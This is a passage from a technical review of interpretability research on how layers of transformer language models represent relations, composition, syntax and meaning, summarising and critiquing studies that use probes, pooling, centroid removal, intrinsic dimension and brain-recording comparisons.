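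Three experiments tested relations between pairs. One involved predicting how likely people think it is to find an object in a scene, such as a tractor on a farm. Another involved predicting whether people consider two things related, such as a church and an organ. The strictest involved predicting whether an animal would eat a food. Its classifier was trained on herbivores and tested on carnivores, or the reverse, so it couldn't succeed by learning which animals go with which foods. Performance on these relations peaked in layers 8 to 12.

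For analogies, Bogdan used texts such as "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken". In the hard version of the task, the invalid analogies swap the last two items ("a chicken and an egg"). Both halves still contain related things, so only comparing them reveals the error. Accuracy peaked in layers 10 to 15.

Bogdan also ran most of these experiments on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. There, relations and analogies both peaked twice.

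| What the probe predicts | Model | Peak layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of one item | 3B, 28 layers | 2–7 | 7–25% |
| Relations between two items | 3B, 28 layers | 8–12 | 29–43% |
| Four-item analogies | 3B, 28 layers | 10–15 | 36–54% |
| Relations and analogies, first peak | 70B, 80 layers | 12–16 | 15–20% |
| Relations and analogies, second peak | 70B, 80 layers | 25–33 | 31–41% |

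The large model's second peak for relations is at about the same relative depth as the small model's only one, so the early peak is the surprising one. Bogdan considers two explanations and calls both speculative. The large model may have two hierarchies, one for fragments of text and a second that builds on the first and handles wider context. Or it may use the wider text to update what it first computed locally. The paper attributes the double peak to scale, but size is not the only difference between the models, because the large one is also instruction-tuned.

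The most informative experiment added about 100 words of filler after the target text and trained the probes on the last filler word. The filler's wording was nearly constant, so it contained no clue to the answer. The probes still did clearly better than chance, but they worked best at deeper layers than they did without the filler. In the 70-billion-parameter model, they worked best around layer 35. Filler placed before the target had almost no effect, so the length of the text doesn't explain the shift.

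The causal mask keeps the filler from changing anything at "apple", so the deeper peak measures how many layers this information takes to reach the last word or to become readable there. Bogdan similarly concludes that deep layers hold narrow facts about earlier text as well as abstractions.

Part of the difference in depth between items, pairs and analogies could come from how far information has to travel rather than how abstract it is. A probe for an item's properties works at the item itself, but processing the last word of an analogy requires information from three other items, and some of that may have to travel through several layers. The gap between pairs and analogies is also small, as Bogdan acknowledges, and the layer ranges overlap.

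### What composition means

An analogy involves several items, but recognising one does not require the model to build a single meaning out of them. Composition does. On the standard definition, which goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege, the meaning of a complex expression is a function of the meanings of its parts and of the way they are combined. For an expression $s$ with parts $s_1, \dots, s_n$, in vector terms,

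$$v_s = f(v_{s_1}, \dots, v_{s_n}, \text{syntactic structure})$$

Idioms are the usual exception to compositionality, since the idiomatic meaning of "kick the bucket" can't be derived from the meanings of "kick" and "bucket". Some researchers also use "composition" to mean chaining facts. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025), for example, a model has to go from a book to its author to the author's year of birth.

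### Merging the vectors of a phrase

Suppose that a model has combined "the canteen" into one meaning by layer 10. It might then no longer need separate vectors for "the" and "canteen", and an experimenter could merge them without doing much harm. This is the idea behind Constituent-Aware Pooling, which Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) introduce in *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?*

The method stops the model at a chosen layer, groups the tokens that belong to one word or one phrase, and replaces each group with one vector. With averaging, the vector for a group that runs from token $s$ to token $e$ is

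$$\bar{h}_{[s,e]} = \frac{1}{e-s+1}\sum_{t=s}^{e} h_t$$

The remaining layers then process the shorter sequence. Besides averaging, Aljaafari and colleagues tried adding the vectors, taking the largest value in each dimension, and keeping only the last vector of the group. A parser supplied the phrases.

The experiments covered eight decoders, from GPT-2 Small with 124 million parameters to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion. The models had to name a term from its definition, give a synonym, or give a more general word. Only questions that a model answered correctly without merging counted, so merging caused any new errors. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy models lost on definitions when the vectors were averaged, before any fine-tuning.

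| Model | Merged units | 1% depth | 25% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | words | 9.2 | 4.9 | 2.6 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | words | 12.3 | 8.6 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | words | 25.0 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 2B | words | 23.5 | 16.2 | 31.0 | 10.6 |
| GPT-2 Large | phrases | 89.9 | 78.2 | 42.1 | 24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | phrases | 94.4 | 89.9 | 74.7 | 62.2 |

Merging phrases did so much damage in the Llama and Gemma models that Aljaafari and colleagues left out those results. They conclude that no particular layer composes meaning. On their account, models keep information in separate token vectors far into the stack and combine it gradually over many layers. They attribute this delay to the training objective, which rewards only the prediction at the top and does not directly reward merging in lower layers. They also argue mathematically that neighbouring tokens tend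 to carry different information, so merging them early would lose a lot of it, but they do not measure how much information the vectors share.

They also report that larger models are more fragile. That holds within the Qwen family at a quarter of the depth, but the 3-billion-parameter Llama model lost more than the 8-billion-parameter one.

Merging whole words did less harm, but it also changed less on the definition task. It removed only about 3% of the positions in GPT-2 and Qwen models and about 10% in Llama and Gemma models, because most words in a definition are already single tokens. On the synonym task, it removed about a fifth of the positions in Llama 3 8B, and averaging a quarter of the way through the layers lowered that model's score by 83.5 points.

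### Are the merged vectors simply unfamiliar?

Later layers might fail on averaged vectors simply because the model never encounters them in training, even if it had composed the phrase correctly. To test for this, Aljaafari and colleagues ran three controls on fine-tuned models. They merged words in the definition task and averaged the results over all four ways of merging.

| Intervention | Llama 3 3B, 25% depth | Llama 3 3B, 75% | GPT-2 Large, 25% | GPT-2 Large, 75% |
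|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge the pieces of each word | 68.9 | 85.1 | 92.3 | 96.7 |
| Same, with the original vector length restored | 67.1 | 82.9 | 95.0 | 96.6 |
| Merge random groups of tokens | 39.0 | 77.1 | 37.0 | 77.9 |
| Merge, then copy the result to every original position | 3.0 | 5.4 | 9.7 | 6.2 |

The numbers are accuracies in percent. Restoring the vectors' length changes little, so unusual length is not the main problem. Random groups do worse than real words, which Aljaafari and colleagues say confirms that the losses reflect linguistic structure rather than unfamiliar input.

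That conclusion doesn't follow. An average of unrelated tokens probably resembles a normal hidden state even less than an average of two pieces of one word does, so the rival explanation also predicts that random groups will do worse. The control shows only that the pieces of a word belong together more than random tokens do.

The copying control supports the rival explanation. It uses the same merged vectors and keeps the sequence at its original length, yet accuracy in the Llama model falls from 68.9% to 3.0%. Since the merged vectors contain the same information in both cases, the difference must come from the format later layers receive it in. If format alone can lower accuracy by 66 points, a drop in accuracy after merging is weak evidence that the model has not composed something.

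The results at the top of the stack support the same conclusion. Averaging phrases at 100% depth lowered Qwen2.5-3B's score by 62.2 points, while keeping only the last vector of each phrase lowered it by 2.4. Almost no processing remains at that depth, so disrupted composition is very unlikely to explain the larger loss. A likelier reason is that averaging mixes the vector that holds the prediction with its neighbours. More generally, merging in a higher layer leaves fewer layers that could still use the merged positions, so damage would tend to decrease with depth whether or not composition was under way.

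*Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022) finds that averaging two vectors also deprives probes for relations between words of information, and recommends concatenating the vectors instead. A model may have a combined meaning for "the hungry student" at "student" and still need "hungry" at its own position. Merging the vectors would then hurt even though the model had already combined the words' meanings.

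In Llama 3 8B, keeping only the last piece of each word a quarter of the way through the layers lowered the score on definitions by 94.6 points, which fits neither explanation well. If the last piece represents the whole word, as Busigin and Pinter found, discarding the others should be fairly safe. Merging also removes only about one position in ten, and losing so few pieces should rarely make a definition unintelligible, so the intervention may be disturbing something other than word meaning.

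The experiments show that later layers still depend on separate token vectors, especially within phrases. Composition may well be spread across layers, but a fairer test would first train the upper layers to work with merged vectors, because the fine-tuning in this study only taught the models the tasks.

### Roles and fillers

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, try to write down a formula for hidden states instead of merging them. They describe a sentence as a set of fillers (its words), each paired with a role (its position in the structure). "Cats chase dogs" has "cats" as subject, "chase" as verb and "dogs" as object.

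Adding up word vectors would lose this structure. With $(1,0)$ for "cats" and $(0,1)$ for "dogs", the sum is $(1,1)$ whichever animal does the chasing. McCoy and colleagues instead give each role a vector too, and bind the two with a tensor product, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. If the subject role is $(1,0)$ and the object role is $(0,1)$, the nouns in the two sentences become

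$$\text{cats chase dogs: } \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{dogs chase cats: } \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The full approximation of a hidden state is

$$h \approx W\left(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\right) + b$$

where $f_i$ and $r_i$ are the vectors for the fillers and roles. The researchers choose the roles. A training procedure then finds the vectors, $W$ and $b$ that bring the formula as close as possible to the model's real hidden states.

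In seven language models, a separate network could perfectly reconstruct simple subject-verb-object sentences from the state at the full stop, at all five depths tested from the first layer to the last. It did equally well with the formula's approximation in place of the real state. However, this network is a six-layer transformer, which makes it a very powerful probe, and its success does not show that the language models use the information.

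A second experiment addresses that weakness. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, McCoy and colleagues replaced the input's hidden states with approximations at every layer, leaving only the fixed parts of the prompt unchanged. On six tasks involving arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of computer code and rewriting sentences, the model's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal. The best-performing formula treated each token's state as a record of that token and all earlier ones, with roles specific to the task.

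They could also edit the structure. To move "clever" from the object to the subject in "The spy helped the clever poet", they subtracted the vector for "clever" in its old role and added the vector for "clever" in the new one. The model then responded as though the input were about a clever spy. The average success rate across 31 types of edit was 90.3%. Edits that followed sentence structure worked, while edits that followed only word order mostly failed.

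Replacing one word with another worked almost as well when the researchers changed only the states at that word as when they changed the states at many positions. Moving a word to a different role worked much less well when they changed only that word's states. Word identity is thus fairly local in this model, while structure is spread across the tokens that follow.

This may be another reason merging phrases does so much damage. If the states at "clever" and "poet" each hold an orderly record of the text up to that point, averaging them blends two records that later layers need separately. A model with well-organised compositional structure could fail the pooling test for that reason alone.

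The role-and-filler results do not show which layer builds the structure. The approximations replace every layer at once, the edits also run across layers, and McCoy and colleagues say they do not explain how models produce these vectors. The formula is also a limited form of composition because it adds up separate contributions from each word in its role, with no term for what a particular combination of words means. If the fillers are just the words, "spill the beans" gets the same description whether the text is about a secret or a kitchen accident. A model can rewrite a sentence in the passive without distinguishing these meanings, so success on such tasks does not show that it has combined the words into the meaning of the phrase.

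## Syntax and sentence meaning across depth

"Bob is hungry, but the canteen is closed" has the same grammatical pattern as "Ann is tired, but the hotel is full", though the two have little meaning in common. "The canteen is closed, although Bob is hungry" means nearly the same as the first sentence but has a different form. With enough pairs of both kinds, researchers can measure how strongly the hidden states at each layer reflect form and how strongly they reflect meaning. They can also test whether the two are separate signals, so that removing one leaves the other intact.

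The BERT pipeline claim is that syntax comes before meaning. This could mean only that syntax is readable at lower layers than meaning is, or that the model needs the syntax to work out the meaning. Evidence for the weaker claim doesn't establish the stronger one.

### Sentences matched in form or in meaning

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, built such pairs to study DeepSeek-V3, an open decoder with 671 billion parameters. They started from 2,098 English sentences of six to ten words, which Google's Gemini had written to fit 96 part-of-speech patterns. For example, "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and its "syntax twin", "A clever fox hid behind a bush", both follow the pattern determiner, adjective, noun, past-tense verb, preposition, determiner, noun. Each original sentence had one twin, and on average the two shared only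 about a tenth of their words.

For meaning, they had ChatGPT paraphrase the same sentences. "We must carefully observe the rules" became "The rules must be followed with care". About 2,000 pairs remained after they discarded those with too many shared words. They also had language models translate every original into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish, and a proficient speaker of each language checked at least 50 of the translations.

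A part-of-speech pattern is only a proxy for syntax. In "I ate the mango with a spoon", the last three words describe the eating. "I liked the twist in the plot" has the same pattern, but its last three words describe the twist. Acevedo and colleagues inspected examples of every pattern and found that each pattern tended to have a single structure. Their method therefore can't show whether a model distinguishes two structures that share a pattern.

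### Centroids and how to remove them

A syntactic centroid is the average of the vectors of sentences that have the same syntactic pattern but different meanings. Averaging should largely cancel the differences in meaning and leave what the sentences share. A semantic centroid is the average of the vectors of a sentence's six translations, which share a meaning but differ in vocabulary and often in word order. It leaves out the English original and its paraphrase.

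Removing a centroid $c$ from a sentence vector $x$ means subtracting the part of $x$ that lies along $c$:

$$x' = x - \frac{x \cdot c}{c \cdot c}\, c$$

This is the same operation as deleting a single direction, except that $c$ can have any length. Suppose a sentence has the vector $x = (5, 1)$, its twin has $y = (2, 4)$, and their syntactic centroid is $c = (2, 2)$. Then $x \cdot c = 12$ and $c \cdot c = 8$, so we subtract $1.5\,c = (3, 3)$ and get $x' = (2, -2)$. The twin also has $y \cdot c = 12$, so we subtract the same $(3, 3)$ and get $y' = (-1, 1)$. With this large shared part removed, the two vectors point in opposite directions.

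Subtracting $c$ itself would be a mistake because, if two sentences had no component along $c$, it would add $-c$ to both and make them look more alike. Acevedo and colleagues saw this when they subtracted the vector of a Spanish translation from both members of a paraphrase pair.

In the example, the part along $c$ accounts for 18 of the 26 units of squared length in $x$, or 69%. In DeepSeek-V3, the real syntactic and semantic centroids together accounted for much less, at most about 40% of a sentence vector's squared length in the central layers.

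### Comparing neighbourhoods

Acevedo and colleagues combined the hidden states of a sentence's last few tokens either by concatenating them, which preserves word order, or by averaging them, which discards it. They used six tokens for syntax and three for meaning.

Their similarity measure doesn't compare a sentence directly with its twin. It compares the neighbourhoods of the two. For each original sentence $i$, they found its nearest neighbour $j$ among the other originals, and then checked how high the twin of $j$ ranked among the neighbours of the twin of $i$. They did the same in the other direction and combined the results:

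$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{1}{N^2}\left(\sum_{i,j:\, r^A_{ij}=1} r^B_{ij} + \sum_{i,j:\, r^B_{ij}=1} r^A_{ij}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of sentences, $A$ is the set of originals, $B$ is the set of twins or paraphrases, and $r^A_{ij}$ is the rank of sentence $j$ among the neighbours of sentence $i$ in set $A$, with 1 for the nearest. If the two sets are unrelated, the average rank is about $N/2$ and the similarity is 0. If every nearest neighbour matches, the similarity is almost exactly 1. With 2,000 sentences, a similarity of 0.7 means that nearest neighbours in one set have an average rank of 300 in the other, which is within the closest 15%. Because the measure uses only ranks, shifting, rotating or uniformly rescaling all the vectors in a set does not change it.

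### Form from the start, meaning in the middle

In DeepSeek-V3, the similarity between syntax twins was above 0.7 at every layer when the token vectors were concatenated. Averaging the vectors instead gave lower similarity, but it was still above 0.4 at every layer. By contrast, the similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers, high in the central ones, and dropped clearly only at the last layer. Averaging raised it, probably because paraphrases express the same content in a different order. Sentences paired with their translations gave similar curves.

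The high syntactic similarity in the lowest layers doesn't require any parsing. As the BERT probes showed, a word's embedding already contains a lot of information about its part of speech, and concatenation keeps the words in order, so a row of embeddings is close to a part-of-speech pattern. Paraphrases are harder to match this way because they use partly different words in a different arrangement. Syntax may therefore seem to emerge before meaning partly because the test of form is easier than the test of meaning.

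Removing the matching syntactic centroid greatly reduced the similarity between twins. As a control, Acevedo and colleagues removed the centroid of a randomly chosen pattern. This usually reduced similarity less, but with concatenated vectors it had a strong effect in the middle layers, which they do not explain. Removing semantic centroids lowered the similarity between paraphrases mainly in the central layers, and removing the centroids of unrelated sentences had a smaller effect. Syntactic centroids accounted for more of the vectors' squared length than semantic centroids in the early layers, but less in the central layers.

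The curves for the smaller Qwen2-7B were similar, but in Gemma 3 12B the similarity between paraphrases peaked much earlier and then fell to its lowest point in the network. The syntactic curves were nearly the same in all three models, so the depth of the semantic peak is the less stable finding.

Syntax also came first during training. Acevedo and colleagues examined versions of Pythia 6.9B saved at different points in its training. Syntactic centroids accounted for up to about half of the squared length very early on, while the semantic share grew later and more gradually, in the central layers. The order in which a model learns syntax and meaning need not match the order in which it processes them once trained.

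### Does meaning depend on form?

Removing semantic centroids from syntax twins reduced their similarity only slightly, about as much as removing the centroids of unrelated sentences. Removing syntactic centroids from paraphrases clearly reduced their similarity, especially in the central layers, and by more than removing the centroid of a random pattern. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that syntax includes information necessary for meaning, such as each noun's position relative to the verb, whereas a sentence's syntactic structure can be preserved without its meaning. They consider the result compatible with the view in linguistics that syntax is an autonomous module.

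Two other tests in the same paper complicate this. In one, a linear probe had to identify a sentence's part-of-speech pattern. In the other, the correct paraphrase's vector had to be among the three closest to the sentence's vector. The table shows success rates in percent at the best-performing layer.

| Model | Removed | Pattern identified | Paraphrase in closest three |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | nothing | 85 | 85 |
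| DeepSeek-V3 | semantic centroid | 85 | 66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | syntactic centroid | 10 | 90 |
| Qwen2-7B | nothing | 82 | 91 |
| Qwen2-7B | semantic centroid | 82 | 66 |
| Qwen2-7B | syntactic centroid | 1 | 92 |
| Gemma 3 12B | nothing | 86 | 55 |
| Gemma 3 12B | semantic centroid | 86 | 42 |
| Gemma 3 12B | syntactic centroid | 1 | 64 |

Removing syntax made the right paraphrase slightly easier to find, so the removal can't have destroyed much of the meaning at those layers. This makes sense because the paraphrases differ from the originals in structure by design, so removing syntax makes the two more similar.

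Another possible reason the neighbourhood measure fell is that paraphrases can share words as well as meaning. "We must carefully observe the rules" and its paraphrase both contain "must", so each may have other sentences with "must" nearby. Removing that shared form would make the neighbourhoods agree less even if the meaning were untouched. The paper doesn't test this explanation. Some meaning could also still be lost in the central layers, since the table covers only the best layer for each condition.

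The evidence that syntax survives without meaning is also weaker than it looks. Removing the syntactic centroid eliminated nearly everything that the pattern probe relied on, but removing the semantic centroid eliminated only part of the meaning, since the right paraphrase was still among the three closest matches 66% of the time in DeepSeek-V3. The semantic centroid also came from translations of the original sentence, so when the experimenters removed it from the twin, which has a different meaning, they were not targeting the twin's own meaning.

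The experiments show that form and meaning lie partly along different directions in these models. They provide less evidence about which one depends on the other. Experiments that steer tense or sentence structure intervene while a model generates text, but Acevedo and colleagues did not.

### How a parse builds up

A syntactic parse contains more than a part-of-speech pattern, because it specifies which words belong together. The usual way to look for it is a structural probe. In "The concert caused a major stir", the verb "caused" links to "concert" and "stir", "concert" links to "the", and "stir" links to "a" and "major". The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so "concert" and "stir" are two links apart and "the" and "major" are four. The probe learns a matrix $B$ that makes distances between hidden states match these counts:

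$$\lVert B h_i - B h_j \rVert \approx \text{number of links between words } i \text{ and } j$$

The predicted parse links all the words with the shortest total distance, and its score is the share of those links that are correct.

Probing studies tend to find syntax easiest to read around the middle layers of a transformer. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, systematically reviewed 337 papers on syntax in transformer language models. For 56 probing studies, they recorded where syntactic information was easiest to read, which was most often the middle layers. The studies typically described syntax as stronger there than elsewhere, rather than confined to those layers. Graichen and colleagues also note that papers differ on where the "middle" layers end and the "upper" layers begin.

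This doesn't contradict the flat syntactic curve in DeepSeek-V3, since working out a parse requires more context than recognising parts of speech. It also doesn't show that syntax precedes meaning, because the count covers the layers where syntax is most readable, which may be well above where it first becomes readable, and there is no matching count for meaning. The literature is also lopsided. BERT and its variants account for 58% of all results in the review, 69% of the papers cover only English, and 81% use purely observational methods.

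*Derivational Probing* goes beyond locating a peak and follows separate parts of the parse. Its "macro" structure consists of the links from the main verb to its direct dependents (such as "caused" to "concert" and "stir"), and its "micro" structures consist of the links within each phrase (such as "the concert" and "a major stir"). For every layer, it trains a structural probe on a weighted mix of that layer and all the layers below, and scores the two kinds of links separately. It then calculates the expected layer for each kind, using the formula that Tenney and colleagues introduced.

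In both sizes of BERT, phrases had lower expected layers than clause structure in all four sentence types tested. In GPT-2 Small and Medium, which are decoders, the expected layers were close together. Building phrases first may therefore be typical of encoders but not of transformers in general. However, the method can't follow how a decoder builds structure word by word. An expected layer is also an average, so similar values in GPT-2 don't prove that phrases and clauses form at the same time. For example, an improvement split evenly between layers 2 and 8 gives the same expected layer as a single jump at layer 5.

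*Derivational Probing* also examines whether the layer at which clause structure forms matters for subject-verb agreement. In "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes", the verb must agree with "senators", not the nearer "architect". BERT-base preferred the correct verb in 984 of 1,000 cases and BERT-large in 983. In BERT-base, clause structure tended to form at lower layers when the model failed than when it succeeded, while in BERT-large it tended to form at higher layers. *Derivational Probing* interprets this as evidence for an optimal range of layers, but the two models show opposite patterns, and the comparison rests on 16 failures in BERT-base and 17 in BERT-large. The experiment also did not change the layer at which the structure formed to test whether agreement would suffer.

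How well a probe can recover a parse may not even be a good guide to a model's grammatical ability. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of syntactic probe on 32 models. Before probing, they subtracted each word's embedding from its hidden states to reduce the influence of the word's own meaning. In most of the models whose layers they plot, the probes recovered parses best from the first half of the network. They then tested the models on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". A model should assign the grammatical sentence in each pair a higher probability.

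How well a probe could recover parses from a model did not significantly predict the model's overall BLiMP score. For some of the hardest tests, Agarwal and colleagues also checked whether the probe had found the link that decides the pair, such as the one between subject and verb. Whether the probe found this link matched whether the model got the pair right in only 40–60% of cases. The overall comparison is across models, so it doesn't prove that any one model ignores the parse in its hidden states. But it gives little reason to treat the best layer for a structural probe as the layer where a model applies its grammar.

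*Beyond Sequence Order* (2026) trains Transformer-XL, an older decoder, with information about sentence structure supplied alongside its information about word positions. The model scored 80.6 on SyntaxGym, a set of grammar tests, when every layer received the structural information, but 73.5 when only the second layer onward received it. Supplying it only from later layers onward also gave weaker results than supplying it to every layer. Early layers can evidently make good use of syntax supplied to them, but ordinary models have to infer it, and the result doesn't show which layers do so.

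### Separate units or separate subspaces

If syntax and meaning are separate signals, they might occupy different units, the individual numbers in the hidden states. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) searched for syntax-sensitive units in seven decoders. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they selected the 1% of units, across all layers, whose activation differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Setting these units to zero lowered accuracy on new sentence pairs by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. The effect ranged from less than one point in a DeepSeek model to 21 in Gemma 3 4B.

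This is causal evidence that models use some of these units for grammar, but it doesn't show that grammar is cleanly separated from meaning. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also selected units that responded when a noun or verb was replaced with another that was equally grammatical. The agreement units overlapped with these word-replacement units by 13%, somewhat less than the 15–23% overlap between different kinds of agreement, so the researchers conclude that the agreement units are mainly syntactic. Yet the agreement units overlapped even less with units for other grammatical phenomena (6–8%) than with the word-replacement units.

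Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue that single units are the wrong place to look. Two signals can be separate even if every unit carries some of both, provided that they occupy different subspaces, meaning different sets of directions. Saha and colleagues look for a matrix $Q$ that turns a hidden state into three blocks:

$$Q h = [z_{\text{syntax}},\ z_{\text{meaning}},\ z_{\text{rest}}]$$

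Training brings sentences with the same structure close together in the syntactic block and paraphrases close together in the semantic block. The researchers compared three kinds of matrix. A permutation only sorts existing units into groups, an orthogonal matrix can also rotate the space, and a general invertible matrix can also stretch and skew it.

They trained on 3,900 sentences, each with a paraphrase and a sentence of the same structure, and tested on 627 others by searching for matching sentences in each block. If $R_{\text{syn}}$ and $R_{\text{sem}}$ are the success rates of the syntactic and semantic blocks at finding a sentence with the same structure, syntactic selectivity is

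$$\frac{R_{\text{syn}} - R_{\text{sem}}}{R_{\text{syn}}}$$

Semantic selectivity is the corresponding figure for finding paraphrases. The table gives results for the single closest match, using the average over all tokens in the next-to-last layer.

| Transformation | Pythia 410M, syntax | Pythia 410M, meaning | GPT-2 XL, syntax | GPT-2 XL, meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
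| Orthogonal | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Invertible | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

A selectivity of 0.94 means that the semantic block found sentences with the same structure only 6% as often as the syntactic block did. Sorting units did little to separate the two signals, but changing the directions separated them well. Saha and colleagues repeated the test at different layers of GPT-2 XL and report that both kinds of selectivity remained robust, so they conclude that the separation persists through the full depth of the network.

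That does not necessarily contradict the weak semantic signal in the early layers of DeepSeek-V3, because the two methods measure different things. Acevedo and colleagues compared neighbourhoods in the unmodified vectors, while Saha and colleagues trained a transformation to bring out the distinction. Training can amplify a signal that barely affects the original distances. In addition, selectivity is a ratio, so it can stay constant across layers while the actual success rates rise or fall.

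Shared words may explain part of the early separation. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that their paraphrases often share many words, and their example paraphrases about a library nearly all mention books, documents and media. Averaged embeddings could match these paraphrases without representing what the sentences assert. The researchers report little overlap between sentences with the same structure, but they counted only identical tokens at identical positions. Averaging ignores position, so repeated words such as "through", "their" and "when" in their examples could still contribute to the syntactic block.

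The language experiments test retrieval. They don't test how removing one of the blocks changes a model's output, though Saha and colleagues name such behavioural tests as a next step. Their result is good evidence that a suitable change of directions can separate form from meaning in these models. It can't establish whether form or meaning comes first, because a distinction that is readable at every layer could have come from the embeddings, and a transformation fitted at one layer doesn't show what that layer added.

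## Whether the middle layers form a separate stage

Many researchers describe a decoder's layers as three stages: the first layers prepare the input, for example by joining word pieces, the middle layers hold the most abstract description of the text, and the last layers turn that description into a prediction of the next token. The high similarity of paraphrases in DeepSeek-V3's central layers fits this account, but it would also fit a gradual change with no stages. A stage is a run of neighbouring layers that do similar work, followed by a noticeable change in that work. The account therefore needs separate evidence that the work changes somewhere near the middle and that the middle layers' description is more abstract than that of any other layers.

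### Intrinsic dimension

Much of the evidence is geometric. The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of independent values needed to locate a point within the set. A mountain road winds through three-dimensional space, but its intrinsic dimension is 1 because the distance from the start is enough to fix a car's position on it. Similarly, a hidden state of 4,096 numbers could in principle vary in 4,096 independent ways, but the hidden states that real texts produce vary in far fewer.

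Researchers estimate the dimension from distances between neighbours. If points lie evenly in $d$ dimensions, the number of points within distance $r$ of a given one grows in proportion to $r^d$. With $r_k$ as the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour, it follows that

$$\frac{r_{2k}}{r_k} \approx 2^{1/d}$$

To reach twice as many neighbours, one has to go twice as far on a road, 1.41 times as far on a flat field, and only 1.07 times as far in ten dimensions. The choice of $k$ matters because distances to very close neighbours mostly reflect noise, while distances to far ones are affected by the curvature of the whole set. A high dimension means that the hidden states differ in many independent ways, but it doesn't show what those ways are.

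### The high-dimensional phase

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, measured the intrinsic dimension of hidden states in five 32-layer decoders: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B, OLMo 7B and OPT 6.7B. They took 50,000 passages of 20 words from each of three text collections and recorded the last token's hidden state at every layer. The dimension was only in the tens, but it rose to a clear peak in the middle layers. In four models this high-dimensional phase began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. In all five models the dimension rose again near the top, usually by less.

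Two controls suggest that the phase depends on processing language. The dimension stayed low in every layer when the words were in random order, and in Pythia the peak appeared only with training. Baroni, Cheng and colleagues found the middle peak again in six models, using a related estimator, in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026).

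To find out what changes at the peak, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues trained probes for some of the sentence properties that Jawahar and colleagues had tested in BERT. Accuracy at predicting sentence length began to fall sharply at or shortly before the start of the phase. Accuracy at detecting disturbed word order, swapped clauses and randomly replaced words reached or came close to its maximum during the phase. So did accuracy at classifying toxic comments and the sentiment of film reviews.

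After the peak, however, accuracy on these more abstract properties mostly stayed level. The results are good evidence that abstract information first becomes readable during the high-dimensional phase, but they don't show that the middle layers hold more of it than the later ones.

### Compression in the same layers

In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) report that the middle layers of Qwen3-8B-Base compress their input, as measured by a fall in intrinsic dimension. They also associate these layers with abstract rules, such as the ABBA pattern shared by "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". A probe that learned such rules from one vocabulary transferred best to another when it used what the middle layers had added to the hidden state.

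One study thus links abstraction to a high intrinsic dimension and the other to a low one. The results may differ because Zhang and colleagues took their hidden states from a model working through school mathematics problems rather than processing random passages of text. Either way, intrinsic dimension alone can't measure abstraction.

A second kind of compression occurs across the tokens within one text. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) found in *Layer by Layer* that a prompt's token vectors concentrate in a few directions in the middle layers of Pythia. They interpret this "compression valley" as the model discarding unimportant detail.

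*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traces the valley to a single token, the special marker that opens the text. In the middle layers, this token's vector becomes thousands of times longer than before. If its squared length is 99 times the total for all other tokens, its direction must account for at least 99% of the overall squared length, whatever the other vectors look like. Removing the first layer's feed-forward output at this token in Llama 3 8B made the valley disappear. The valley is therefore poor evidence that the model has condensed the meaning of the words.

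Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still propose three stages, but for a different reason. The long vector appears together with attention heads that concentrate on the opening token and so move little information between the other tokens. On their account, models mix information between tokens in roughly the first 20% of layers, do little mixing from there to 85% of the way through, and then refine the output. But in some models the mixing stage is just the first layer. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) reports a milder valley in models with modified attention or residual connections and links this to their better performance, so a sharp compression stage doesn't seem necessary for a good language model.

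### Predicting brain recordings

Brain recordings let researchers compare layers without labelled sentences. They play stories to volunteers, record their brain activity, run the same words through a language model, and fit a linear regression that predicts the activity from one layer's hidden states. Intermediate layers usually predict the activity better than the last layer does. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a survey, reports this for several types of model.

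*Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (Cheng and Antonello, 2024) proposed that models first build up a description of the input and then use it for prediction. A larger study, *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello, 2026), compared six OPT and Pythia models and three speech models, using fMRI brain scans of three people who each listened to about 20 hours of podcasts and recordings from electrodes on the brains of nine others.

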